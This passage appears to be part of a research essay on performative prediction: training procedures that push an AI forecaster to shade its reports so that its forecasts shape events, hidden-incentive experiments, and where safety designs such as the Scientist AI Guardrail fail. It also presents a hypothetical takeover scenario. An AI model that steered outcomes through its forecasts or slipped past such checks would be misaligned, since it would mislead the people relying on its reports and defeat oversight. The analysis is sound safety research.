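Scatter between runs of the forecaster doesn't translate directly into r either. If the audience's reaction is linear, errors in its guesses that average out to zero change neither the expected chance of a bank run nor the incentive. Scatter in the forecaster's own report does weaken the incentive for an evidential forecaster, because a report that is high by luck is no evidence about the copy's answer. Suppose the scatter and the forecaster's uncertainty about its own typical answer are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.041 and 0.1. Raising the report by one point then raises the expected guess by 0.86 points, which is equivalent to an r of 0.86. If the standard deviation of that uncertainty were 0.02, the equivalent r would be 0.19. Scatter doesn't weaken the incentive for a functional forecaster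 in this way, since changing the algorithm's typical answer changes it in every copy.

### Is real anticipation too weak to matter?

A sceptic could object that real audiences guess forecasts too poorly and react too little for the effect in the bank example to matter. The bottom row of the table supports this objection. The gain there is 0.00005, so a developer comparing two algorithms on separate sets of such questions would need about 88 million forecasts from each before the difference reached twice its standard error.

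Spiro's results also support the sceptic. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and checked whether people's forecasts moved towards those of three language models. After allowing for movement towards the truth, he estimated that people's forecasts moved towards the models' by 0.023 for each unit of difference, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If events responded to forecasts with a slope of 0.073, the top of that interval, and the audience guessed the forecast perfectly, then with q* at 1/3 the forecaster would shade its report by 1.4 percentage points and gain 0.00017.

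That test was weak, however. Spiro estimates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he found. His later human forecasts also start in February 2023, before the models he compared them with existed. Metaculus users had little reason to defer to the models, because they are skilled forecasters and outperformed all three.

The evidence on guessing is much less favourable to the sceptic. People who can query a forecaster can often get within a few percentage points of its answer at little cost. In the World Cup study, web search added about 11 cents to the cost of a forecast. Where anticipation has little effect on the outcome, the reason is more often a weak reaction than poor guessing. Nobody changes the result of a football match by anticipating a forecast of it, so the slope is close to zero however good the guesses are. The sceptic is probably right about most questions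 people now ask AI forecasters, and about private systems whose inputs and past answers stay secret. The objection fails where a widely available model forecasts something like a bank run or a debt crisis, because the people who can work out the forecast also have money to move.

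## Which training procedures produce a forecaster that uses the correlation

Developers choose a neural network's data, its loss and a procedure for adjusting its weights, but rarely its decision theory. Training determines how the network picks its reports. With the same Brier loss and the same depositors, one common procedure moves the bank forecaster towards the honest report of 1/3, and another moves it towards 0.

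### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the standard framework for data that respond to a model in the original *Performative Prediction*, three years before Hardt and Mendler-Dünner surveyed the field. A model has parameters θ, such as the weights of a network. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. In this framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and different parameters may produce different data. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data it produces:

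PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have lower loss on the data this one produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), so they differ whenever ε is not zero. The linear bank example has the same form, with μ = 0.1, ε = 0.4 and X = −1. The stable θ is 1/6, which gives a forecast of 1/3, and the optimal θ is 1/2, which gives a forecast of 0.

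Perdomo and colleagues built the framework for predictions that people see and act on, but its definitions require only that the data depend on the parameters. They interpret D(θ) as the distribution that results from setting the parameters to θ. In the bank example, this is the distribution that results from installing an algorithm, including the depositors' reaction to their copy of it.

### Two ways to train the bank forecaster

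Suppose the forecaster reports the same number every morning and the depositors always have the latest version. The supervisor starts with a version that reports 0. Runs occur on 20% of mornings, so 0.2 best fits her records and she installs a version that reports it. The depositors now expect 0.2, so runs occur on 28% of mornings and the next version reports 0.28. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure *repeated risk minimisation*. It produces the same series of numbers that the causal forecaster computed internally, but here each step takes a round of data collection.

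She could instead minimise the deployed forecaster's loss directly. Because the depositors have the latest version, q-hat equals q and the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2q². Its slope is 0.4q, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 multiplies the report by 0.6 each round.

| Round | Retraining, starting from 0 | Minimising the deployed loss, starting from 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
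| 2 | 0.280 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.072 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0 |

Each procedure starts where the other one ends and moves away. To see why, split the slope of the deployed loss into two parts:

0.4q = (1.2q − 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.8q).

The first part is the change in the loss when only the report changes, and the second is the change when only the depositors' expectation changes. Retraining uses only the first part because it treats every recorded outcome as a fixed label. Minimising the deployed loss uses both, so it accounts for the algorithm's effect on the labels. At 1/3 the first part is zero and the second is 0.133, so minimising the deployed loss lowers the report.

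In this example, retraining raises the deployed loss from 0.200 to 0.208, then to 0.216 and 0.219, on its way to 0.222, although each new version fits the latest data better than the version it replaces. A supervisor who watched only the loss might decide that retraining was damaging the forecaster and go back to the version that reported 0.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upwards steeply enough, and if the data do not respond too strongly to the model's parameters. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions, but their bound on the distance grows as the data respond more strongly. The bank's depositors respond strongly, and the stable and optimal forecasts are 1/3 apart.

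Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, see such gaps as a reason to look beyond stability. They develop algorithms that minimise performative risk directly, and identify conditions under which that risk is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one. Performative risk can fail to be convex even when the loss is. In the bank example, the Brier loss is always convex in the report, but the deployed loss is convex only when the slope of the depositors' reaction is at most one half. Minimising performative risk makes sense for a company that wants the lowest possible loss by any means. But the supervisor wants accuracy without influence, and such an algorithm would train her forecaster to shade its reports.

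### What each procedure rewards

Most forecasters first learn from events that were over before the forecaster existed. Nobody had a copy of it then, so the labels cannot depend on its algorithm. If bank runs occurred on 20% of comparable mornings in the old records, supervised learning produces a forecaster that reports 0.2. That is too low once the depositors have a copy. Training has not rewarded the forecaster for using their reaction or taught it to allow for it.

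Some developers aim for a forecast of this kind. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) discusses a predictor that estimates what would happen if nobody deployed a system. The predictor does not minimise performative risk, but in one setting it is stable under retraining, because a developer can recover the same estimate from data collected after deployment. At the bank, it would keep reporting 0.2, which is correct for a bank whose depositors have nothing to copy.

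Online learning on erased forecasts, the procedure behind the counterfactual oracle, picks up the depositors' reaction. After each erased forecast, the update moves the report towards what happened. If the forecaster reports 0, a run still follows a fifth of the time. The average slope of the loss is then −0.4, so the updates push the report up until it reaches 1/3. An evidential forecaster would have a lower expected loss if it kept reporting 0, but the updates correct this shading like any other inaccuracy.

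Reinforcement learning turns the loss into a reward and makes well-rewarded reports more frequent. To learn, the forecaster has to try different reports, usually by drawing them at random from its current policy. If the events are already over, the reward depends only on the report, and the incentive is the same as in supervised learning. If depositors react during training, the result depends on whether they can foresee which reports the forecaster will try.

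If the depositors' copy makes its own random draws, it is no more likely than usual to have given 0 when the original tries 0. Experimental reports then carry no information about the depositors, so the most accurate report earns the highest reward and training leads to 1/3. The result is different if the copy repeats the original's random draws, or if the developer trains the forecaster in a simulator that sets the anticipated forecast equal to the report. In both cases, the depositors expect 0 whenever the forecaster tries 0. The average loss is 0.200 for reports of 0 and 0.222 for reports of 1/3, so the forecaster learns to report 0.

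Developers of language models often have the model answer the same question several times and reinforce the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers face the same outcome, the part of the loss due to the day's unpredictability is the same for each, so it doesn't affect the comparison. When depositors expected 0, answering 0 has an expected loss of 0.200 and answering 1/3 has an expected loss of 0.178, so training favours 1/3.

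*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse, 2021) proves a more general result about learners that estimate the reward for each action and come to prefer the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's environments, the reward can depend on the learner's policy as well as on its action. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the learner has that policy. The result is that these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, provided that they keep exploring.

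In Newcomb's problem, this leads the learner to take both boxes. Suppose it takes one box 99% of the time, and the predictor predicts by drawing independently from the same policy. The million is then there in 99% of rounds, whichever action the learner tries. Taking one box averages $990,000 and taking both averages $991,000, so the learner shifts towards taking both. As it does, the predictor leaves the box empty more often, until the learner gets about $1,000 a round. In the bank example, reporting 1/3 is ratifiable but reporting 0 is not. Bell and his co-authors also found environments where such a learner can't converge to any optimal policy, and others where it normally doesn't converge at all.

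An older experiment had the opposite result. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested standard learners on a prisoner's dilemma and a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot decides about a repair. In both, they learned the action with the highest expected utility, and the paper suggests adding techniques from causal decision theory where that is undesirable. This result does not contradict the theorem if the simulated prediction followed every action, including experimental ones. The learners could then detect the correlation from their rewards, as the forecaster can when the depositors' copy repeats its random draws.

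*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead approaches learning in such environments with infra-Bayesian agents, which consider a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst of them. The paper argues that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately represents the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

A developer can also install several versions in turn and keep the one with the lowest loss. If the depositors copy each version, this favours 0 over 1/3, as it did when she scored only hidden mornings. But the difference is only 0.022, so she would need about 1,500 mornings with each version before it reached twice its standard error. At a single bank, that is about six years of working days per version. A company that forecast runs at thousands of similar banks could collect the data much faster.

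She would get a different answer if she ran both versions every morning while the depositors copied only the installed one, because both versions would then face the same outcomes. With the 1/3 version installed, its expected loss would be 0.222, compared with 0.333 for the version that reports 0. Choosing by score therefore favours shading only if each version faces an audience that has anticipated *that version*.

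### Experiments with hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a selection step of this kind changes a learner's behavior when its loss stays the same. They call an incentive *hidden* if acting on it would improve the learner's score but training does not lead the learner to do so, and *revealed* if training does, given enough data and capacity.

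In the first test, a predictor gives two numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error on both. Both targets average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the predictor gives more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target has no variance in the next round. Giving just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round but makes the first target easier to predict in the next.

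Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent did not give up accuracy on the second target to make the first one easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, the predictors often did make this trade.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward in the current round by 0.5 and raises it in the next by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Each learner's own training counted only the current round, so it should have learned to defect. The learners almost always did when there was no selection, but many learned to cooperate when there was, especially in large populations with short intervals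 between selections.

Part of the explanation is that selection has a longer time horizon than the learner's own training. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round and was based only on that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was then relying on a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so is receiving the benefit. A learner that switches to defection gains 0.5 in the first round, but gets −0.5 in every round after that and soon ranks among the worst. Selection by score could favour a shading forecaster in the same way, because a version that reports 0 usually faces depositors who expected 0.

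To isolate the effect of correlation, they removed the selection step and used Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. The learner usually took the action with the higher average and acted at random 10% of the time. If its previous move was equally likely to be either action, regardless of its current move, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. If the learner always repeated its previous move, defecting would average −0.5 and cooperating 0. Cooperating has the higher average when the two moves match more than three times in four.

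In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. The experimenters started each run after a cooperative move and gave the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this starting point, the learners always ended up defecting. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, though Krueger and colleagues did not prove that it would last forever.

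These results are compatible with the theorem about ratifiable policies, which covers only learners that settle on a policy. While a policy stays fixed, random experiments do not reveal a correlation between one move and the next. In the cooperative runs, the average rewards for the two actions stayed almost equal, and in several of these runs the learners cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that consistently preferred cooperation would have cooperated about 95% of the time, so these learners had probably not settled. Their averages still included rewards from when they followed other policies.

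Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, every Q-learner passed the test.

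Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping worked less well in the simulated recommendation service that Farquhar and colleagues later used for path-specific objectives. In 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection was associated with larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes.

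These experiments are good evidence that a selection step can reveal an incentive that gradient descent leaves hidden. They are weaker evidence about anticipated forecasts, because in every test the learner's earlier outputs physically changed its later circumstances, and nobody predicted what it would do. The Q-learning runs come closest to the bank example because the learner mistook a correlation for an effect of its current action, but they depended on a contrived starting point.

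### Forecasters that look the same in training

Even a procedure that never rewards shading may produce a forecaster that shades later. The outcome of a past event doesn't depend on the forecast, so a causal forecaster, an evidential one and one that simply reports its estimate all give the same number and get the same loss. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce a causal forecaster by default, since the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the system predicts. But they point out that a clever system that also considers non-causal links would behave like a causal one on those questions. It could then behave differently after training, if it could gain from a correlation.

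Training on past data would correct a forecaster that shaded its reports even on the old mornings. Reporting 0 when the chance of a run was 20% would add 0.04 to its expected loss each time. But past data can't rule out a forecaster that shades only when it sees signs that depositors have a copy, because the old records contain no such mornings.

Hudson and Treutlein also give a reason to expect training to produce a system that just reports its estimates. A system that maximises its score has to estimate the same probabilities and then work out which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, this extra calculation makes no difference in training, so a training process that favours simpler solutions would tend to leave it out.

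This argument is fairly convincing for a network trained only to forecast past events, but weaker for a general-purpose language model. Developers have trained such a model to earn rewards on many other tasks, so it may already have learned to work out which answer scores best. It might need to learn little more to use that ability in a forecast.

A system that only reports its estimates can still have a harmful effect. Hudson and Treutlein describe a *consequence-blind* oracle, which ignores every connection between its own report and the world, causal or not. Its picture of the world may still be accurate and include a copy of itself. To predict what people will do, it may have to predict what the copy will say, which may mean predicting what the copy expects another copy to say. If the oracle finishes this reasoning, it reaches a self-consistent forecast. In the case of the threshold depositors,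 that could be the forecast that makes a run almost certain.

AI safety researchers disagree about whether careful credit assignment, meaning control over which results training rewards, is enough to prevent trouble. One side argues that developers create the problem when they publish a forecast, let people act on it, and then update the system on whether it came true. On this view, developers who train only on forecasts that nobody sees before the event never reward the system for making its own forecasts come true.

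The other side replies that a superintelligent system could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts are possible even if it never encountered one in training. In one hypothetical, a system trained to continue texts considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and studied the system's weights. The hostile AI would have filled the solar system with copies of a particular continuation, chosen because writing it would turn the system into that AI. Since this continuation would then be by far the most common, the system writes it and so brings about the takeover it predicted. Defenders of careful credit assignment find this far-fetched and consider the dangers of AI agents more pressing.

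The two sides are answering different questions. Careful credit assignment determines what the updates reward, and the bank example suggests that it works even when depositors have a copy of the forecaster. Updates on hidden forecasts push a report of 0 back up to 1/3, even though the algorithm affects the depositors the whole time. But updates can correct only what the forecaster does during training. If the depositors first get a copy after training ends, nothing corrects a forecaster that starts to shade its forecasts unless the supervisor keeps updating it, which she can do only on the few forecasts she hides.

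### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) includes questions that test whether a language model can work out what a given decision theory recommends, and others that ask which choice the model itself favours. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory more on the second.

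*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, an expanded version of the dataset. Its 407 capability questions are multiple-choice and concern agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or interact with near-copies of themselves. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper independently checked all the answers. Random guessing would score 40%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

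Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Cooper and colleagues leave these out of their index because they have no agreed right answers. Anthropic's system cards (its reports on its models' abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 also report that better decision-theoretic reasoning went with more support for evidential answers. DTBench can rarely distinguish evidential theory from functional theory, because the two give the same answer to most of its questions.

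*Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on how language models behave in Newcomb-like problems, found a similar leaning. It collected 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 problems. On average, 84% of the responses supported evidential theory. But the models answered 93.8% of the capability questions about evidential theory correctly, and only 48.7% of those about causal theory. Some of the apparent preference may therefore come from trouble working out what causal theory recommends.

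A stated preference may also be a poor guide to behaviour. The blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that a model's stated reasons for taking one box may not be its actual reasons. In the post's informal trials, models seemed less likely to cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma than to take one box, although the two problems have a similar structure. A model that had only learned the popular answer to the puzzle might behave this way, and it would have no particular tendency to shade a forecast about a bank.

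In all of these tests, the model recommends an action or says what a theory implies. The bank forecaster instead gives a probability after somebody else has worked out what it will say, and is scored on that probability. The high scores on DTBench suggest that current models could follow the reasoning behind shading if someone explained the set-up, but they don't show whether a model would shade when asked for a forecast.

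A researcher could test this with two instances of a model. She would tell both that the chance of a simulated event rises from 40% to 80% as the second instance's forecast rises from 0 to 1. She would also tell them that the first instance's forecast will receive a Brier score, and then compare their forecasts with the actual chance of the event. An honest forecaster that allowed for the reaction would report 2/3, and an evidential one that expected the two answers to match would report 1. A forecaster that overlooked the reaction might report 0.4. The researcher could therefore tell an oversight, which lowers the report, from deliberate shading, which raises it. In the original bank example both lower the report, so she could not tell them apart.

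## Predictors that treat their own reports as interventions

A developer who keeps whichever forecaster scores best after deployment can end up with one that skews its reports. She can avoid this by never using the events that follow a forecast as a reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a forecaster that learns under this restriction. The forecaster is the core of Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. An earlier overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. The design pursues intelligence while limiting the other two.

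### A posterior as the target

The forecaster, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Its target is a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every account of how the world might work and favours shorter accounts, and then update it on a fixed dataset. The prior and dataset together determine one correct answer to each question, and the training loss is zero only if the Predictor always gives that answer. No computer can calculate such a posterior exactly, so a real Predictor would approximate it.

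The dataset labels most text as a statement somebody made. If a newspaper writes that a bank is sound, the dataset records that the newspaper wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. This labeling is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the people whose words it reads, including their goals.

Under the ban on rewards from consequences, the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers would bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* introduces the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also makes predictions. If he forecasts his own match, he can make the forecast come true by how he plays.

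A Predictor may still learn to *predict* consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest one construction that splits the loss into two parts. The first trains the Predictor to explain the dataset, and the second trains it to extend those explanations to future events. Errors in the second part do not change the explanations, so the Predictor can't adopt a belief about the past for the sake of its convenient later effects. If developers observe what happened after a forecast, they can add that outcome as an ordinary record to a larger dataset for the next Predictor.

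These rules remove the incentive to shade the report in the linear bank example, where the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.4 × q-hat. If the Predictor knows that the depositors' copy gives the same number as it does, the posterior is 1/3. A report of 0 would then be an error, because training compares the report with the posterior, regardless of the score that follows.

### Choosing a number to release

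Bengio and colleagues distinguish the Predictor's answer from the number that the system releases. The Scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, controls what is released and may withhold an answer. The Predictor must be able to estimate how likely an event would be if the Scaffold released any given number, and it must treat that release as an intervention, written do(release = q).

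A Predictor that treats the release as an intervention can update its beliefs about the future, since people may react to the number, but it must not update its beliefs about the past, because a number set from outside is no evidence about what came before. The past here means the dataset and anything that could have caused it. To teach this, developers could set up toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome, and add the results to the dataset.

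The Scaffold then looks for a number that the Predictor would still endorse after its release:

q = Q(run | data, do(release = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability. This is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, with the Predictor's estimate of people's reactions in place of their actual reactions.

The depositors make a run 99.9% likely if they see a forecast above 0.5, and 10% likely otherwise. If they have no copy and wait for the published number, as we assume for now, the Scaffold finds two solutions, 0.10 and 0.999. It must choose between them by criteria that people have written down and can audit. If, for example, the criterion is to prefer the number with the lower predicted probability of harm, it releases 0.10.

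If no number satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. For the drivers who avoid a road whenever the forecast probability of a jam is 0.5 or more, that number is 0.5, which is still off by 0.5.

A second check, the Guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing a forecast would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a set limit, the Scaffold withholds the forecast. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.10 if nothing is released and 0.999 if a forecast of 0.999 is released. The release would raise the odds of a run from 1:9 to 999:1, a factor of about 9,000, so any sensible limit would block it.

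### Shuffling the future

Removing explicit rewards may not remove every preference, so Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical test. A *shuffle* swaps some possible futures for others without changing the past or the probabilities that the prior assigns. For example, it could swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year. A Predictor is *consequence-invariant* if no shuffle changes its answers. It must therefore give heads the same probability as tails, whatever might depend on the toss.

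The exact posterior always passes, because a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data. A useless Predictor, such as one that gives the same answer to everything, can also pass. A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly fail, because its errors won't be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask only that the training process treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. They admit that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour and leave open exactly how it relates to the ban on consequence-based rewards.

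They illustrate the test with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the released prediction, except that it can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Every prediction in that range is self-consistent, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A Predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +5 could predict 3/4 whenever the marker was left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it was right of +5, and each prediction would match the actual probability.

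Consequence-invariance excludes the strategy for reaching +5, which leans right at both −3 and +3. A shuffle can swap left and right throughout the future, so an invariant Predictor that leans right at −3 must lean left by the same amount at +3.

Bengio and colleagues state two of the protection's limits in the example itself. First, a Predictor can steer the marker towards 0 and still pass, because steering it right from the negative side and left from the positive side is symmetrical. Second, the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles turn an event into a different one that the Predictor can also express as a question. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

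A footnote adds a third limit. The left-right swap preserves the prior only because the example's prior assigns equal probability to all possible release policies. If the prior were certain of one self-consistent policy, that policy would be the posterior and would pass the test. Even the policy that steers towards +5 would therefore pass if the prior were certain of it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no definition of invariance can accept the posterior without being sensitive to the prior.

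In a second version of the example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random offset after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. No invariant Predictor can then steer towards any particular position. This holds for any prior over release policies, because the shuffle changes only the random offset.

### When the depositors have a copy

Bengio and colleagues give definitions that have clear consequences for the sealed bank forecast, although they do not discuss forecasts that people work out in advance. Suppose the threshold depositors run a copy of the Predictor overnight. At eight in the morning, the Scaffold searches for a number to put in the file.

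Setting the release to a different number doesn't change the copy's answer, because the depositors already have that answer and, in the Predictor's causal models, a later event can't cause an earlier one. The rule about beliefs about the past doesn't guarantee this, because the depositors run the copy after the dataset is complete, so its answer counts as part of the future.

Let m be the Predictor's probability that the copy gave a number above 0.5. The condition for release becomes

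q = 0.999m + 0.10(1 − m) = 0.10 + 0.899m.

The right-hand side does not contain q, so each m has exactly one solution. But the copy also gives that number, and the depositors react to it.

| Probability m that the copy's number is above 0.5 | Number released | True chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The Predictor's forecast is accurate in the first and last rows, where it has worked out what its own copy would answer, and wrong in the middle rows, where it has not. A better Predictor would therefore end up in the first or last row, but being better at prediction does not determine which.

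When the forecast was public, the Scaffold found both solutions and used an audited rule to select the safer one. Now it finds only one solution, so the rule has nothing to select between. As with the causal forecaster that faced these depositors, the outcome depends on the system's initial belief about its own algorithm. Here that belief is m, which comes from the prior and the dataset.

Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior is unique, and that a problem with fixed points arises only when the Scaffold chooses what to release. The first claim is mathematically right, because Bayes' rule gives one posterior for each prior and dataset. But it does not settle the forecast here, because a prior that leads to the first row and a prior that leads to the last are both correct about the copy. The problem with fixed points therefore arises in the choice of prior instead of in the release.

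Nothing requires the designers to check how that choice affects the bank. Bengio and colleagues want a neutral prior, which favours short explanations regardless of what the resulting Predictor would cause. Nothing in such a prior favours the outcome where depositors stay calm. Their results also exclude cases where someone has engineered the prior or the data to steer events, but in the bank example an unintended bias in the prior is enough to steer them.

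The dataset may not settle m either, because the developers collected it before the new Predictor existed, so it contains none of that Predictor's answers. If it contains records of earlier forecasters raising alarms on similar mornings, the new Predictor might expect its copy to do the same. Later datasets could then confirm a mistaken starting belief. A Predictor with m = 0.6 releases 0.64, and runs follow on nearly all such mornings. The developers record the runs, and the next Predictor learns to report 0.999. If the first Predictor had started with m = 0.3, runs would have followed on a tenth of such mornings, and its successor would have learned to report 0.10.

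Consequence-invariance helps only in a special case. Suppose the event has a 90% chance if the depositors expect a number above 0.5, a 10% chance if they expect one below 0.5, and a 50% chance if they expect exactly 0.5. If the prior is perfectly balanced, a shuffle can swap the event with its absence and high answers from the copy with low ones. An invariant Predictor must then report 0.5, which is self-consistent. But if the Predictor gives a high answer from the copy a probability of 0.51 and a low one 0.49, its estimate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.508. The copy's number is then also above 0.5, so the event has a 90% chance. If the prior treats the copy's answer as already settled by the past, no shuffle can change that answer, and the test doesn't constrain it.

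The Guardrail does not help either. It compares releasing a number with withholding it, and neither affects depositors who have already read the copy's answer, so the estimated increase in the odds of a run is zero even if the number is 0.999. The main safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues has the same limitation. It limits the probability that training produces a "dangerous" Predictor, meaning one whose deployment behind the Guardrail raises the odds of harm too far above what they would be if it never answered. A Predictor whose copy sets off the run is safe by this definition. The theorem also relies on dangerous Predictors being rare, since they must make many coordinated errors, but a Predictor in the last row of the table makes none.

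If the depositors have a copy of the Predictor, that copy is a second Predictor that interacts with the first. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee is for a single Predictor and leave interacting Predictors to future work. Their guarantee therefore does not cover widely available copies, and none of this contradicts what they prove.

The outcome would be different if the depositors had asked the supervisor's own system overnight. The formal model has one release variable per question, regardless of who asks. If the depositors submit the same question with the same data, setting that variable changes what they read, and the Scaffold again finds both solutions. A designer could try to extend the variable to private copies, which would resemble the intervention in functional decision theory. The Scaffold's preference for 0.10 would then calm the depositors only if they had also copied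 the rule it uses to choose.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events, since people consult an oracle to act on its answer. But he wants to remove the oracle's choice among several self-consistent answers, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to get the outcomes it prefers.

He rejects the alternative of asking how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer, a suggestion he attributes to Fornasiere and colleagues and to earlier work by Bengio's group. Someone who asks this question intending to read the answer already knows that its premise is false. If the event depends on what she comes to believe, the answer gives its probability in a situation she is not in.

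The objection is strong for the founder in his startup example, who wants to know how her company will do once her investors have read the forecast. It is weaker for a bank supervisor who is deciding whether to step in, because she needs to know what would happen if she did nothing.

Heitzig's oracle answers with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Its *reaction function*, f(C), gives the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set C. The function also covers the empty set, which represents a refusal to answer.

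It is not enough to ask that f(C) lie in C. In the startup example, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes, but it is useless. Heitzig asks for more because readers may narrow an answer down. Someone who hears "between 0.2 and 0.4" may settle on 0.3 and act on that. A set is *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result when readers adopt some part of it:

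C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

No way of narrowing the answer can then make it false, and it includes no probability that readers could not bring about.

To find such a set, the oracle starts with the empty set and adds the reaction to a refusal. It then adds the reactions to every answer it can form from the numbers it has so far, and repeats. A larger set allows more readings, so each step can add reactions but never removes any. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that an operation with this property has a smallest fixed point, which here is a strongly self-consistent set contained in all the others. The oracle reports that set. The process approaches it if f is continuous and the set also includes the limits of the numbers in it.

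In the linear bank example, suppose the depositors have no copy of the oracle and read its published answer. Publishing a single number p makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.4p, an interval has the same effect as its midpoint, and refusing to answer leaves the chance at 0.2. The oracle may answer only with intervals, and it starts at 0.2. If depositors settled on 0.2, the chance would rise to 0.28, so the interval must extend to 0.28. Repeating this step raises the upper end through the same values as retraining, and the final interval runs from 0.2 to 1/3. If the supervisor publishes the whole interval, its midpoint is about 0.267, so the chance of a run is about 0.307, which lies inside the interval.

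Heitzig proves a general version of this result. He assumes that higher forecasts never make the event less likely, that the response is continuous, and that the reaction to an interval always falls within the range of reactions to its individual numbers. The smallest answer is then the interval between the probability after a refusal and the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach from that probability. So although he objects to counterfactual questions, one end of his interval is close to the counterfactual probability.

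His startup example breaks the third condition. He supposes that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards 0.4, which is also her chance if the oracle refuses to answer. The smallest set then includes every probability from 0.10 to about 0.26, and separate points up to 0.40. It leaves out the self-consistent forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, because a process that starts at 0.4 drifts down towards 0.1.

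For designers who dislike this, Heitzig offers an "even-handed" variant. It starts from the reaction to a refusal and every self-consistent single-number answer, and gives an answer from 0.10 to 0.90. He leaves the choice between the two rules to the designer. Neither rule inherently favours high or low probabilities, and both fully determine the oracle's answer once the reaction function is set.

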